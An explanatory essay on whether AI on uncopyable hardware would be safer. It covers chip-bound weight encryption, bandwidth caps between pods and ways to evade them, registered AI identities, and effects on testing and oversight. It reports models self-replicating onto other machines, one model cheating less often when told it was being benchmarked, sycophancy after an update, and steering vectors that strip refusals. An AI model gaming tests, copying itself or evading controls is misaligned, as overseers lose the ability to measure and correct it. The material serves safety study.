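Developers are likely to keep using hardware they can copy. Anyone who wanted to keep digital AI systems separate could still try making each model work on only one chip or limiting what chips can send each other. Engineers have proposed both, mostly to stop theft or to enforce limits on AI training rather than to prevent merging.

### Keys made from manufacturing differences

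Digital circuits hide the physical differences between chips, but a chip can turn those differences into a secret key. A circuit that does this is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. It takes an input (the challenge) and returns a string of bits (the response) that depends on tiny variations the manufacturer can't control. One kind uses SRAM, a fast memory found in most computers. When the power comes on, the two halves of an SRAM cell push it toward opposite values. The halves never match exactly, so a typical cell starts at the same value, 0 or 1, nearly every time.

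*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) compares 37 designs that need no changes to existing hardware. In the SRAM designs, the responses of two different chips differed in about 43 to 51 per cent of their bits, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Repeated responses from the same chip differed in fewer than 10 per cent of their bits.

A key has to be exactly right, so these small errors matter. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the usual error rate at 1 to 5 per cent per bit. At 5 per cent, a chip that read a 256-bit key straight from its response would get every bit right only about once in 500,000 attempts. An error-correcting code makes the key far more reliable. If the chip uses 15 response bits for each bit of the key and takes a majority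 vote, it gets the key wrong only about once in 21,000 attempts at the same error rate. The chip also has to store helper data that links its responses to the key, and Li and Merchant note that few studies measure how much an attacker could learn from this data.

Designs that wait for memory cells to lose their charge take one to six minutes, which is too slow for a running AI system. Those that read memory too fast and use the resulting errors take 3 to 90 milliseconds.

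### Locking a model to one chip

*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes how to bind a model to a chip. The model's owner sends the chip challenges over a secure connection and records its responses. Later, the owner encrypts the weights with one of those responses and sends them to the chip along with the matching challenge. The chip generates the response again, corrects any errors in it, and uses the result to decrypt the weights one layer at a time. Another chip would give a different response and end up with useless weights.

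In a test on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 15 million weights, the encryption cut accuracy without the key from 93.6 per cent to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among the test's ten categories. An attacker who retrained the encrypted network on 1 per cent of the original data raised its accuracy to only 14.7 per cent. A smaller network for handwritten digits recovered to 96 per cent when the attacker had a tenth of the data, but a network trained from scratch on those 6,000 images could probably reach much of that accuracy.

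This method has to decrypt the weights before using them. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access can read unencrypted weights from a chip's memory, even if the chip has confidential computing, a feature that protects data as it moves through the system.

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving the stored weights scrambled and using the key to rearrange the signals they multiply. Suppose four neurons output 3, 0, 1 and 5, and the next layer multiplies these by 1, 2, 0 and −1, for a sum of −2. The owner stores the weights in a different order, as −1, 1, 2 and 0. A chip with the key moves the signals into the same order, 5, 3, 0 and 1, and still gets −2. Without the key, a chip leaves the signals in their original order and gets −1.

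LLA does this in groups of 16 neurons in one part of a language model. It chooses neurons that have an unusually large effect on the output, then mixes their signals so that an attacker can't restore the model by finding a few important ones. With 2,048 protected neurons, the key has 7,168 bits and adds less than 0.1 per cent to the model's calculations. The researchers calculated this figure without building a chip.

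The researchers tested LLA on four models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, all of which became unusable with a wrong key. They then attacked the locked models, assuming that the attacker had the scrambled weights and could query a working copy. One attack built new keys from its most successful guesses, and a more effective one used gradients to search for the key. Within a two-hour limit on a single workstation, the gradient attack returned at most 86 per cent of the protected neurons to their correct places when 256 were protected, and at most 38 per cent when 8,192 were.

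A rival could use far more computing time than two hours on one workstation, so these results don't show that the lock is secure. Older locks have done worse. When Li, Zhao and colleagues tested one that flips the signs of signals instead of rearranging them, the gradient attack recovered the entire key for one of the models. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) targets a related scheme that flips the signs of whole columns of weights.

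### Why locked weights can still be pooled

These locks protect a model's owner from other people. The owner still has the original weights and the keys, so it can encrypt the same model separately for each of a million chips, and every chip will do the same calculations. If the chips can send out the weight changes they compute, the owner can average those changes and send each chip an updated model that only that chip can use. The developer usually has the most to gain from pooling, and these locks wouldn't stop it if it holds the keys.

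To prevent pooling, a chip would also have to block the release of its weights and any changes to them. Other machines could still learn from its answers, a method called distillation. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might use it to replace the whole locked part of a model.

The method from Lyu and colleagues makes such copying traceable but doesn't prevent it. The chip slightly raises or lowers each of the model's output scores according to the bits of its PUF response. A student model that trains on those scores picks up the pattern, and the owner can recover it from the student's answers to identify the chip that produced the scores. The pattern survived ordinary fine-tuning but weakened with long retraining. All the identities in the tests came from different parts of one physical chip's response, so the experiment didn't establish how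 well the method distinguishes separate chips.

### Limits on connections between chips

Another approach restricts communication between chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed a "fixed set" of chips that can communicate at high speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside the set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group a pod. Each chip would check that the others belonged to its pod and would stop working if it detected tampering. The paper also describes a more flexible version, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many others it can communicate with. A regulator or another trusted body could raise or lower the cap.

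The limit is meant to prevent anyone from assembling enough chips to train a very large model without permission. It would also slow the exchange of weights between pods, though copies inside one pod could still pool everything.

Suggested bandwidth limits differ widely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, traces a proposed limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod to a US government request for comment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests network equipment with a physical switch that changes its speed between about 400 gigabits and 1 megabit per second. The aim is to make large training runs about 100 times slower.

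The table shows how long one link would take to send a trillion one-byte weights. The last column shows the time for an update a hundredth of that size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites DeepMind research that cut the communication needed for training by a factor of about 100.

| Link speed | All the weights | Update a hundredth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
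| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 22 hours |

A cap of 1 gigabyte per second would rule out averaging after every training step, but copies could still exchange all their weights once a day and spend only about 1 per cent of their time on it. The cap would also have to cover the pod as a whole, because if each of 256 chips had its own 1-gigabyte-per-second connection to the outside, the pod could send all the weights in about four seconds.

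The 1-megabit cap is a much more serious obstacle. It would make copying a whole model over the network impractical, but copies could still exchange a compressed update about once a day. Training methods that need little communication are also improving. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Even the strictest cap, 1 megabit per second, would let through 10,000 sentences per second at 100 bits per sentence. At that rate, all the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged while working on the Navier–Stokes problem would take about an hour and a half to send, based on the earlier estimate of their size. This is partly deliberate, because the design in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is meant to let pods exchange inputs and outputs quickly so that people can still use the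 models. Pods that couldn't share weights could therefore still teach each other and work together.

An attacker could also evade a cap by compromising a few chips and using them as a bridge between pods, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. A few chips could be enough because an averaged gradient has one number per weight, however many chips contributed to it. A trillion one-byte weights would also fit on a portable drive, which someone could carry between pods.

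Export controls give another reason for doubt. Early US controls on AI chips relied partly on limits to interconnect speed. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of those controls by the think tank CSIS, manufacturers could get around the limits by understating a chip's speed or selling chips with adjustable speeds. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative. Limits on a data center's network equipment could come sooner, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had rewired it.

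### A registered identity for each AI

David Brin, a writer trained as a physicist, proposes separating AI systems by identity instead of by limiting what they can exchange. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he suggests that, to be trusted, every AI above a certain level of ability should keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware memory, which would tie its registered identity to a physical object.

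Brin considers a simpler option, a register of identities on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter). It seems secure under present theories, but AI systems might come to understand those theories better than people do and find ways to cheat. A physical anchor should be harder to fake. A PUF would work as this anchor, since anyone with a record of the chip's earlier responses could challenge it and check the answer.

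Registration would help with accountability. An AI can copy itself, split into parts or combine with others, which makes it hard to tell which system caused a harm and who is responsible for it. If each system had a lasting identity, people and other AI systems could keep track of its conduct and refuse to deal with systems that lacked an identity.

The proposal does much less to prevent merging. Only the kernel has to stay in one place, so two registered systems could swap weights every second and keep separate identities. A company could register a thousand kernels for a thousand copies of one model, which would look like a thousand individuals. Systems that merged by agreement, as Dai describes, could register their successor as a new AI. To prevent any of this, the registrar would have to define how different two systems must be to count as two and then inspect them, and a kernel alone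 doesn't make that inspection possible.

If nobody can copy the kernel, an AI loses its identity when one memory chip breaks. A backup would prevent that loss but would also let someone run two systems under one identity. Brin's argument about blockchains may also apply to hardware, since an AI that could defeat the best cryptography might find flaws in a chip's security.

### Who could remove the restriction?

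All these digital measures depend on someone who can change or waive them. A model's owner can issue new keys, and a regulator can raise a cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chips communicate only with permission from a "governor", and suggests requiring signatures from several governors so that no single one has control. If three of five signatures were required, one corrupt or careless governor couldn't lift the restriction, but any three could. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one party disable their chips, because it would give that party leverage over them.

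Nobody can switch off the physical differences between analog chips with a signature, but anyone with enough skill and money can work around them without permission by measuring the chips, retraining the model or preparing it for variation in advance. The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | Who can remove or get around it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights locked to a chip | Whoever has the keys or the original weights | Pooling by the owner, teaching through outputs |
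| Limits on connections | Whoever sets the cap, or an attacker who compromises a few chips | Pooling within a pod, compressed updates, teaching and teamwork through text |
| Registered identity | Whoever runs the register | Pooling, teaching, teamwork and shared goals |
| Analog device variation | Anyone able to measure the chips or retrain the model | Adjusted copies, teaching through outputs, teamwork and shared goals |

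Some hardware uses digital memory technology but has analog properties unique to each chip. In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) built a neural network on commercial flash memory in which one layer is a random pattern of conductances that differs on every chip. They trained the network with Hinton's forward-forward algorithm. Weights trained around one chip's pattern should work poorly on other chips, and the owner has no key to give away.

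An ordinary digital chip could also come close to mortality in Hinton's sense if it derived a key that nobody else ever recorded, learned on its own, stored its weights only in encrypted form, and never released them or any changes to them. Its knowledge would then be lost if the chip failed. But the manufacturer would build the rule against releasing weights into the chip's design or its built-in software, so it could leave the rule out of the next model or remove it with an update. Developers would have strong reasons to ask for that.

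## Would AI that cannot be copied be safer?

If developers gave up these advantages and built capable AI on uncopyable machines, people would gain some protection, because several of the ways digital AI could get out of control depend on copying. But many of the tools people use to test and correct AI also depend on copying.

### Slower accumulation of knowledge

The slow teaching that Noema magazine highlights in its account of Hinton's Romanes Lecture could be a benefit. A group of analog machines would probably take longer to surpass human abilities, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

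Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, measured how much ability survives when a language model has to teach a successor from scratch. The parent was a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and the child had the same design but started with random weights. The child trained on about 2 billion tokens of the parent's writing and on the parent's probabilities for each next token. After about two days on a rented data-center chip, it had about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scores 25 per cent on a four-option test and the parent scores 55, the child would score about 35. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept only a third, a great-grandchild would have about 4 per cent of the original margin.

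The same result also shows how much a short course of teaching can achieve. The parent had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many as the child, and a well-funded company could teach for much longer. It is unclear whether longer teaching would close the gap. One curve that fits Hintze's results levels off at about 41 per cent of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits them equally well.

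Slower learning protects people only if it leaves them enough time to react. A machine that studied 100 times as fast as a person could get through 20 years of schooling in about ten weeks. The protection also depends on nobody running copyable AI at the same time. If digital machines learn faster, as Hinton believes, a country that gave them up would fall behind any country that kept them.

### Escape and reproduction

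In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues showed that some AI models can put working copies of themselves on other machines without human help. To stop such an AI, people would have to disable every copy. An AI that worked on only one machine couldn't make working copies elsewhere, so destroying that machine would destroy the AI.

This assumes that the AI has no other way to extend its reach. It could still train a digital model to imitate it, direct other AI systems over the internet or persuade people to act on its behalf.

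Uncopyable machines might also evolve in a way that digital copies don't. Evolution requires offspring that differ from their parents and pass on those differences. A copied file is identical to the original, so Hintze argues that a model that spreads by copying its weights cannot evolve. Even when Hintze built tiny models that made small random changes to their weights as they copied themselves, the same two-character change to the models' code switched off the random changes in 12 populations. Models that copied themselves exactly took over because random changes often broke the copying code.

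Analog machines that reproduced by teaching couldn't avoid errors so easily, so their descendants would keep varying. Traits that helped a machine find more students could then spread even if no developer wanted them. The computing time required prevents this for now. Hintze estimates that producing 100 better-taught children of the small Qwen model would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

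### One update for every user

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday.

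If each user had relied on a separate analog machine, no single transfer of weights could have changed every machine in two days. But the machines would also have to be trained on different signals. OpenAI thinks one cause of the flattery may have been a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a million analog machines on those same ratings might make them all flatter users, though it would take longer.

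Uncopyable machines would lack one of the two fixes OpenAI used. Late on Sunday, the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. Analog machines could receive new instructions just as quickly. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A machine that is mortal in Hinton's full sense has no previous version to restore. Its developer would have to train it out of the habit, and could not undo the retraining if it made the machine worse.

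The lack of a backup could also make people slower to act against a suspect AI. A company can withdraw a digital model and keep the file, but the owner of a machine holding $100 million worth of unique learning would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence before wiping it.

### Can separate AIs check one another?

Developers often use one AI to check another's work. A checker with the same weights as the AI it checks is likely to miss many of that AI's mistakes. A group of different machines might catch more, but only if they make different mistakes.

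Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a fraction p of false claims, the fraction that both accept is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always make the same ones. The table gives some examples.

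| False claims each model accepts | Correlation (ρ) | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Two checkers that differ at all are much better than two identical ones, but further differences help less than accuracy does. When their errors have a correlation of 0.36, halving each checker's error rate helps almost as much as making the errors independent.

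Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights, training small classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, instead of the same family, lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. They also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

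All these models have different weights and still share many errors, so different weights alone would not make analog machines good checks on one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as AI improves. A developer who wants independent checkers would probably do better to vary the training data and methods, which is possible on digital hardware too. The checkers would also have to report one another, and systems able to merge by agreement might not.

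### Testing a machine that exists only once

In the Nobel Prize organization's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said an advantage of digital AI is that researchers can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias. A model that learns from biased parole decisions will make biased recommendations, but researchers could measure that bias by giving it thousands of cases twice and changing only the prisoner's race the second time. People behave differently when they realize they are being measured, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests.

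AI models now show this effect too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

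The effect doesn't always make models look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at the test's purpose, which may be why it worked.

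Frozen weights therefore help researchers detect a misleading measurement, though they don't prevent one. peralice could compare many runs of the same model with and without the extra line because every run started from identical weights. A machine that kept learning might remember the first run during the second. Stopping its learning would help, but an analog machine would still drift, and some brain-like hardware changes whenever it is used.

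Copying also allows one set of tests to cover every machine. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries. For a digital model, that result applies to every copy run under the same conditions. A million unique machines would need 3 billion tests for the same confidence in each one. If inspectors instead tested a sample of 3,000 machines and found none faulty, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were faulty. That could still leave almost 1,000 faulty machines in use.

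### Repairs and inspections

Safety researchers sometimes work with a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, for example to detect that the model is about to give a wrong answer. Researchers can also change a model's behavior by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to its activations. Both tools depend on how the specific network represents information. *PRISM* (2026) notes that a steering vector can't be copied directly even between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, because their activations use different coordinates.

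Researchers can learn to translate between different models' activations. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same prompts and trained a small network to predict one model's activations from the other's. About 1,000 conversations were enough to train it. Across 42 pairings of seven models, this translation let probes built for one model detect wrong answers to trivia questions in another, but not very reliably. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, the probe picked out the wrong one 66 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

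A safety team could use the same approach on unique machines, but it would need a map for each machine, access to its activations and a way to check that every repair had worked. If the machines kept learning, the maps would go out of date. Sudakov and colleagues used their maps to transfer steering vectors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so anything that prevents repairs from being transferred would also prevent some attacks.

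Teaching a repair through examples is also unpredictable. In the bear experiments by Tang and colleagues, stating the preference in the first person in the teacher's training documents made it stronger in the teacher, but less of it reached the student. A developer therefore couldn't assume that the machine with the strongest safety habits would be the best at passing them on. Hintze's child model matched its parent least on text unlike the parent's usual writing, which suggests that rules for rare emergencies might be among the first to be lost.

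In the 2023 LessWrong discussion of Hinton's idea, a commenter called nicky objected that a mortal computer would be a "one-off, opaque black-box". Internal readout points would make it less opaque but also easier to copy, because if inspectors can read every weight and signal, a second machine can learn from the same readings. A machine that is very hard to copy will therefore usually be very hard to inspect.

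### Hardware that assembles itself

Rager and Webster examined this problem for nanowire networks, a type of neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware. A manufacturer places a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface, and the wires settle into an arrangement unique to that device. Nobody designs the network or knows its exact structure in advance. Rager and Webster consider this a major challenge for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, and knew of no hardware-level research on it. They also point to a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing with only one paragraph on misaligned AI.

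They do see ways to make the hardware easier to understand. They expect an external digital computer to train the networks, at least at first, and suggest that researchers could use it as a reference for studying the wires. This would help most if the device didn't change after training. The reference would also preserve some of the learned knowledge outside the device, making the device less mortal.

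Current nanowire networks have mostly short-term memory, which Rager and Webster think makes long-term self-improvement less likely. They would be more concerned if the networks gained long-term memory or if engineers learned to control how the connections change. Both advances would also make the hardware more useful, so researchers have reason to pursue them.

They also worry that these devices could be cheap to make. Self-assembly might not need the clean rooms and precise machinery of a chip factory, and hobbyists could eventually buy benchtop kits. Governments would then find it harder to monitor who was building advanced AI. An AI on such a device couldn't copy itself, but people could make new devices in many places, and limits on chip sales would do little to stop them.

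### More intelligence per watt

In the same LessWrong discussion, the gears to ascension worried that analog hardware might exceed human intelligence per watt sooner than digital hardware would. The writer considers intelligence per watt important for judging how fast AI could take off and when people would be at serious risk of losing power to it.

Low power use would weaken a current safeguard. Hintze notes that a large language model could hardly spread in secret today because it needs so much computing power. Machines as capable as a person that each used only 20 watts, as a brain does, could run almost anywhere, and one megawatt could power 50,000 of them.

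This danger comes from the hardware's efficiency, not its uniqueness. The gears to ascension thinks computing inside memory is enough to get the benefits Hinton imagines, and engineers can do that with copyable weights. But if governments promoted analog AI as a safety measure, they would be paying to develop the efficient hardware that worries the writer, and companies could then use it to run copyable models.

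### What the comparison with people shows

People have unique brains and teach each other slowly, yet they have formed states, armies and companies that can do far more than any individual, so unique hardware probably wouldn't prevent machines from acting together either.

Human power is easier to limit because people are separate. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can expose secret plans. If ten people know about a plot and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If they were identical copies who always made the same choice, the chance would be only 10 per cent. But people's independence comes largely from their different families, friends, beliefs and interests. Ten analog machines made by the same company and trained on the same material to please the same customers could all stay silent, even if their weights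 were completely different.

Human institutions also benefit from people having roughly similar abilities. A police force can arrest a brilliant criminal because it has many officers and the criminal isn't thousands of times more capable than they are. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says he knows of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and that evolution put a lot of work into making that happen. Institutions might control machines that were somewhat more capable than a person. Unique hardware would help if it kept each machine near that level by preventing it from absorbing what thousands of others had learned. But unique hardware sets no upper limit on what a single machine can learn, especially if the machine is very large, very fast or able to run for centuries.

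If each machine were far more capable than any person, keeping them separate would mainly affect how they dealt with one another. Some might side with people, or rivalry might stop any one of them from taking control. But rivalry between powerful groups doesn't reliably protect weaker ones. European powers fought one another for centuries while conquering peoples on other continents.
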